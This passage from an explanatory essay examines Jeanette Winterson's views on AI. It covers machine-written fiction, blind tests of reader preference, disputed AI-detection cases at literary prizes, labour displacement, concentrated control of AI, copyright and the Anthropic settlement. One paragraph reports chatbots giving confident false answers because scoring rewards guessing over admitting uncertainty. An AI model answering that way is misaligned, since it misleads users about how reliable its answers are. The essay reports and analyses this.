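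That answer is a little hasty, because dice surprise people too. Turing gave a better one in the same paper, that a machine might learn. Winterson thinks Lovelace "was right then", about a machine of cogs and levers, but that the question is open again. Winterson guessed that Lovelace, Lord Byron's daughter, would not have wanted a machine to write poetry, although Lovelace did think the engine might compose music.

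Half of the objection no longer fits, because nobody at OpenAI ordered the model to write about marigolds or could have specified the story line by line. It is harder to say whether the model originated anything. In the story's best phrase, the narrator calls itself "a democracy of ghosts", as if the people whose words it learned from were voting on its next one. Iversen admired this as inventive, then found out that the phrase comes from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pnin*, whose hero does not believe in an autocratic God but does believe, dimly, in a democracy of ghosts. The model put Nabokov's words to a new use. A poet who did this deliberately would get some credit, but nothing in the story suggests that the model was alluding to anyone.

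Winterson still thinks people have an advantage. She told Walsh that when humans run out of data they make "astonishing leaps" between unconnected things, and art has always been good at this. Recent work in mathematics makes such leaps look less like a human speciality. In May 2026 a writer in the New Statesman listed solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, among the things AI had yet to do by itself. In September OpenAI published a solution to one of them, which proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it, so it isn't clear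 who made the leap. Even so, the agents produced a proof that no published text contained, which is more than rearranging what people had already written.

AI's progress in mathematics and chess may not help us much in predicting how well it will write fiction. The New Statesman article argues that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as it can with a proof or a chess game. A computer can't check in the same way whether a story is a masterpiece, and there are few masterpieces for AI to learn from.

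### What readers prefer when they don't know

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers from postgraduate creative writing (MFA) programmes and three language models imitate 50 acclaimed authors. Then 28 expert judges and 131 lay judges compared the results in pairs, without knowing who had written them. When the models had only a prompt, the experts preferred the human writing in 82.7 per cent of cases. After the researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on those authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing in 62 per cent of cases. The lay judges preferred the AI writing both before and after fine-tuning. In interviews afterwards, the expert writers described something like an identity crisis.

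*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports 10,920 such judgements by 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 other readers with a college education. It appears to overlap with the later paper, so the two should not count as separate confirmations. When the AI was only prompted, the trained readers favoured human writing about eightfold for quality, while the other readers leaned towards AI. But the other readers hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained readers.

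These results support Winterson more than her critics. The experts disliked the prompted writing, as Michel disliked Altman's story, but their dislike disappeared when the models were better trained. It should have remained if the problem were simply that machines have no intentions. The tests don't address two of the objections, though. They used excerpts, so they can't show whether a model can write a whole story that develops. The models were also imitating known authors, which is what Cave means by replication.

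They also weaken a comparison Winterson likes to make. She told Walsh that the camera upset mediocre portrait painters but delighted Picasso, because it freed painting from having to represent things. She would like to work with a language model herself, in the same spirit. But a photograph was a new kind of picture, whereas the fine-tuned models produced the same kind of prose as the writers they beat.

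### Suspected stories

Everybody knew that a machine had written the story Winterson praised, whereas the quarrels of 2026 were about stories whose authors said they had written every word. In May *Granta* published "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a Trinidadian writer who had won the Caribbean section of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. According to Scroll.in, the dispute began when the writer and researcher Nabeel S. Qureshi pointed to passages he thought typical of ChatGPT.

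The New Statesman's case against Nazir rests largely on style. The article lists sentences built on "Not X, not Y, but Z" and similes that make little sense on inspection, such as a girl who "smiled like sunrise over a sink". It also notes that things hum in Nazir's story, as they do in the first paragraph of Altman's. Pangram, an AI-writing detector, rated the text "100% AI written", and the article concludes that there is no reasonable doubt.

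However, the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, cleared all five regional winners of AI use after reviewing their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents and talking with them at length, according to Brittle Paper's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize Clears Regional Winners of AI Use* (2026). Nazir then won the overall prize. *Granta* has stopped publishing the winners.

Two more prizes had similar trouble that autumn, as NPR reported in *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). The Caine Prize for African Writing investigated its winner, Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, after an article in *The Atlantic* said his story seemed to be written by AI. The investigators found that he had worked on it for a total of 27 hours and let the award stand. The organisers of the Prix Goncourt dropped a novel by Thélyson Orélien from their longlist, although he denies using AI.

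All the accused writers were nonwhite. In *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026), ML Kejera argues that AI detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write "non-standard" English. The evidence for this is mixed. NPR notes that a Stanford study found such a bias in many detectors in 2023, before the detector Pangram was available, and that most studies of Pangram have found no cases where it wrongly flagged non-native English as AI writing. Even so, a writer's drafts are better evidence of how he wrote a story than stylistic features, such as how often he describes things as humming.

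Winterson's article leads Ingram to ask whether it matters who wrote something if it moves us. It plainly matters to readers. Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) quotes Louise Doughty, the chair of the Commonwealth judges, calling Nazir's story poetic and deeply moving, while his accusers took its similes for machine-written nonsense. Authorship also matters to Winterson's praise, because she admired the OpenAI story for reflecting on its own limits. If a person had written it, those limits would not have been the author's.

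## Who does she think should control AI, and who should be paid?

Winterson has long been hopeful about AI but worried about the people who own it. "I am not afraid of technology: I am afraid of humans," she told The Irish Times in 2023. She was troubled that a small, secretive group controls AI and decides what everyone else hears about it, and she wanted to take the conversation away from the "tech bros" and into the mainstream. In Grand Journal's *Jeanette Winterson on ghosts, tech bros, and what her success taught her*, she says the human side has always worried her, because people are greedy, mean-spirited and warlike. When the interviewer asks a question from her own TED talk, whether we are smart enough to survive how smart we are, she answers "No", then adds that she is still an optimist.

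### A machine that does the work of eight men

Her main evidence against humans is the Industrial Revolution, especially in Manchester, where she was born. She described it to Toby Walsh in Sydney as a kind of parable. Somebody invents a machine that does the work of eight men. The owner puts seven of them out of work, pays the eighth half his old wage, and then wonders why everybody is starving and wants to smash the machine. His wage bill would fall by fifteen-sixteenths, and he would keep the saving, minus the cost of the machine. She said the benefits of progress take a long time to filter through, and meanwhile people in Manchester lived to 30 on average, with ten to a basement and no running water. According to the UNSW Sydney transcript, Walsh called the first 50 years "pretty painful" for working people.

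The history mostly supports her. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 per cent. Her parable leaves out the new jobs that cheap cloth created, but these seldom went to the weavers who had lost their work.

Walsh expects AI to be just as disruptive and much faster, because a company can release a new model to a billion customers overnight. Winterson thinks the middle of the job market will suffer most, since society will still need plumbers, gardeners and people at the top, but perhaps not many in between. She said this is a problem only if those people have no money, so she wants a society that will "share the goodies" and a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. She did not say how large the payment should be, who should pay for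 it or how to persuade them. She jokingly told the audience to go to Walsh's office and tell him to do more.

Winterson thinks such a change is possible because people make up the way they live as they go along. She told Walsh that scarcity is not a law of physics like gravity, and that people could "write a better story". Her book *One Aladdin Two Lamps* (2025) has a similar theme. It combines the *One Thousand and One Nights*, in which Shahrazad stays alive by telling the king a story every night, with Winterson's own discovery, as a working-class girl, that books could help her change her life. Imagination can show people that poverty is not inevitable, but it does not settle who would pay for the basic income.

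She gives a more practical answer when she talks about Manchester. She told Grand Journal that the factories brought women together for the first time, and that the women saw they worked as hard as the men and asked why they earned less. She traces both trade unionism and feminism partly to this. When Walsh called the weekend a gift of the Industrial Revolution, she countered that it was "hard won".

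But workers could win it because the mill owners needed them. Winterson quotes Friedrich Engels's remark that Manchester showed what happens when men treat each other only as useful objects. With AI, she says, the objects have become useless, and she accuses the technology investor Peter Thiel and others like him of trying to abolish everybody's job. The charge is a caricature, but the difference between useful and useless matters because useful workers can strike. If a machine can do the job, a strike costs the owner little, so striking, which eventually won workers a share of the gains from the mills, may not work again. People would then need her basic income more and have less power to demand it.

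### The priesthood and its products

In Sydney, Winterson called the people who run AI "a high priesthood of a few males". She said that everyone else, men included, is a passive consumer, and that even experts like Walsh no longer know what Sam Altman is doing. She was harsher when she spoke to Grand Journal, complaining that the industry's leaders have read nothing and know nothing about history, philosophy or religion, yet are in charge of the future.

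Walsh was only "a little bit" worried about the secrecy. He said that about 10,000 people have a PhD in AI and still exchange ideas, and that he could recreate ChatGPT if he had Altman's billions. If he is right, the main barrier is money, and "priesthood" is a misleading word because priests keep their power by guarding knowledge. The public could understand AI and still have no say in it. Wider involvement would have to include some power over the companies, through regulation or public ownership of the computers.

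Winterson wants regulation, at least to protect children. She complained that governments had failed at "simple stuff" such as keeping violent pornography away from 11-year-olds. Walsh replied that politicians were waking up, and Australia has since barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main social media platforms. She was less hopeful about AI in general. In 2023 she urged people to use it "while it is in our control", but in Sydney she said "We can't control it" and asked how people might influence it instead.

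She also blames the men who make AI for some of its faults. "We gender it, don't we?" she said to Walsh, then pointed out that AI has no sex. The crudest examples are the sex robots she attacks in *12 Bytes* and has Ron Lord sell in *Frankissstein*. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, which both launched in the United States with a woman's voice and were built to take orders, are more ordinary examples.

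Winterson makes the same complaint when she jokes that chatbots "machinesplain" their false answers, a play on "mansplaining", which people associate with Rebecca Solnit's essay *Men Explain Things to Me*. Walsh agreed that designers had chosen the confident manner. He explained that each answer has probabilities behind it, so they could have made the system say when it was too uncertain and tell the user to look the answer up. This is largely right, but it could have happened even if the designers weren't vain men. Researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025 that the usual tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that answers "I don't know". Companies can change the scoring, so they are still responsible for the result.

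Winterson has mixed feelings about AI companions. Discussing Mark Zuckerberg's plan to offer people AI friends, she said he had already ruined the social life of young people all over the world, and that this was where she was not optimistic. But she also said she would love a chatty system at home that asked about her day. In Penguin's *The human experience and AI with Jeanette Winterson*, she predicts that people will fall deeply in love with such systems, and isn't sure it matters whether the systems care about them, because so many people are wrong about who loves them. In one of her ghost stories, a widow keeps her dead husband as an avatar, a digital character in a virtual world. The avatar is as bad a husband as he was, and she falls in love with a computer program instead.

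These views are consistent if she objects to the companies that sell AI. She often compares AI companions with teddy bears, which children love without coming to harm. But a company that sells attention or subscriptions might make more money when people talk to its companion for longer, and it can adjust the companion to encourage this, whereas nobody earns more when a child spends longer talking to a teddy bear. The comparison explains why people get attached to machines, but it isn't a reason to trust companies with that attachment.

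### "Fodder for big tech"

Winterson is much more specific about copyright. In December 2024 the British government proposed to let companies train AI on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. She objected in a statement the following February, reported in The Bookseller's *Jeanette Winterson hits out at UK government over AI plans*. She said that writers' work is "not just data" and that big tech should not read it just "because they can". She pointed out that Britain passed the first copyright law in 1710 and that Dickens fought for copyright in the following century. She added that protecting polar bears means looking after the ice floes, not putting the bears in a zoo, and that writers likewise need a way to make a living.

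She made this statement a month before she praised the OpenAI story. The two positions are compatible, since someone can admire the story and still think OpenAI should have paid for the writing used to train its model.

She also signed a public letter asking Keir Starmer to support Baroness Kidron's amendment to a data bill. In May 2025 The Bookseller's *Industry leaders urge Prime Minister to enforce copyright law* named her among the signatories, along with the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro. The Independent counted 400 signatories, including Paul McCartney and Elton John. According to the law firm BCLP's *AI and copyright*, the amendment would have forced AI companies to disclose the copyright material they had trained on, and given a regulator power to enforce this. Authors can't ask for payment if they don't know that a company has used their books. The House of Lords backed Kidron on 12 May,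 but Parliament passed the bill the following month without the requirement.

### The Anthropic payment

By the summer of 2026 an AI company had paid Winterson. China Daily's *Literary icon launches the Chinese edition of her latest work* (2026) reports that she "has worked with" Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, that Anthropic used her books in its training text, and that she was happy about the payment.

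At the Shanghai launch, her translator Yu Shi suggested that people might be lucky if an AI learned about love from Winterson's books and then advised them. Winterson replied that this had already happened. *珍妮特·温特森：如何谈论“爱”这件最难的事* (朱, 2026), an article in the business news outlet Yicai, quotes her as saying that a company, which the article does not name, had put her works on its servers and paid her very generously, and that she might buy herself an AI girlfriend with the money.

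No published source settles whether this was a fee for permission to use the books or a share of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. A judge approved the settlement in July 2026, a month before her trip. NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* reports that the settlement covers more than 300,000 writers and that one of the main plaintiffs, Charles Graeber, is entitled to about $3,100 for each of his two books. Authors have to split the money with their publishers.

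The timing and the rarity of licences suggest that the money came from the settlement. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, attributes that rarity to the big AI companies' court cases over training. But "worked with" sounds more like a licence, and Winterson said in Shanghai that she and some of her friends had received offers to collaborate with AI companies. She also talked as if she already had the money, whereas NPR wrote after the judge approved the settlement that authors "may soon" receive theirs. The tense point is weak evidence, because it relies on a remark reported in Chinese.

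The phrase "very generously" doesn't decide the question either, because Winterson has written more than 30 books and screenplays, and ten eligible titles would bring in about $31,000 before the publishers took their share. Some of her books may not be eligible. London Freelance Branch's *Authors due money from Anthropic ‘AI’* explains that the settlement covers only books registered in time with the US Copyright Office. Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* links to a searchable list of the covered books, but finding a title there would not rule out a separate licence.

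A licence would give Winterson what she campaigned for, while a settlement would compensate her after a company had taken her books without asking. The case did not establish that AI companies must pay authors for training. As NPR explains, the court did not find training on copyrighted books illegal, so long as the company pays for the books. On that view, Anthropic could buy a copy of *Oranges Are Not the Only Fruit*, train on it and owe Winterson nothing more.

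Still, the authors got a large sum by acting together, much as the mill workers had. Graeber was proud that a "ragtag bunch of authors" had stayed united against Anthropic, although he said the years of travel and lost work had left him poorer.

### Product and process

Winterson remained critical of the tech industry after the payment. She told China Daily that "we see books as beautiful, wonderful things", while the tech world sees them as training data. It wants only the product, she said, "but we love the process". She compared writing to cooking dinner, when you want to find the ingredients, do it beautifully and change things around a little. Of the tech companies, she said "they are taking that away". She also said that Google DeepMind had invited her friend, the composer Max Richter, to play Beethoven because it wanted to know how hard it is to compose a very complex piece. In her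 view, the company saw composing as a problem to solve faster. Her account is secondhand, and DeepMind might describe its aims differently.

Winterson had already contrasted books with data in her copyright statement, but her tone had changed. In Sydney she had stressed that humans are trained on data too, had wanted to work with a language model, and had thought it an open question whether a machine could originate anything. In Shanghai she said that AI just keeps copying the things we call books. The setting may explain part of the change, since she was speaking to young readers anxious about competing with AI, and the launch of a book about love was a natural place to defend human feeling.

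AI may not take the process away. Winterson told the same audience that people can go on creating and nothing can stop them. But AI can take away the income that gives a professional writer time for the process, which was her point about the polar bears. Loving the process won't protect that income, because readers buy the product. People still cook for pleasure although shops sell ready meals, but few of them make a living from it.

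She ended on a hopeful note about China, telling China Daily that AI was affecting young people there "tremendously" and that, since Europe and America were not solving the problem, "maybe it's going to be you guys". The headline of a newspaper post on NetEase, *2026上海书展，珍妮特·温特森：战胜AI的希望在中国年轻人身上* (2026), turned this sort of remark into a claim that the hope of defeating AI lies with young Chinese people. That is stronger than her "maybe", and it treats AI as an enemy, though she had spent years recommending it as an alternative. She offered no policy for China either. In 朱's account, she told the young people in the room that if they didn't like something, they could change it.
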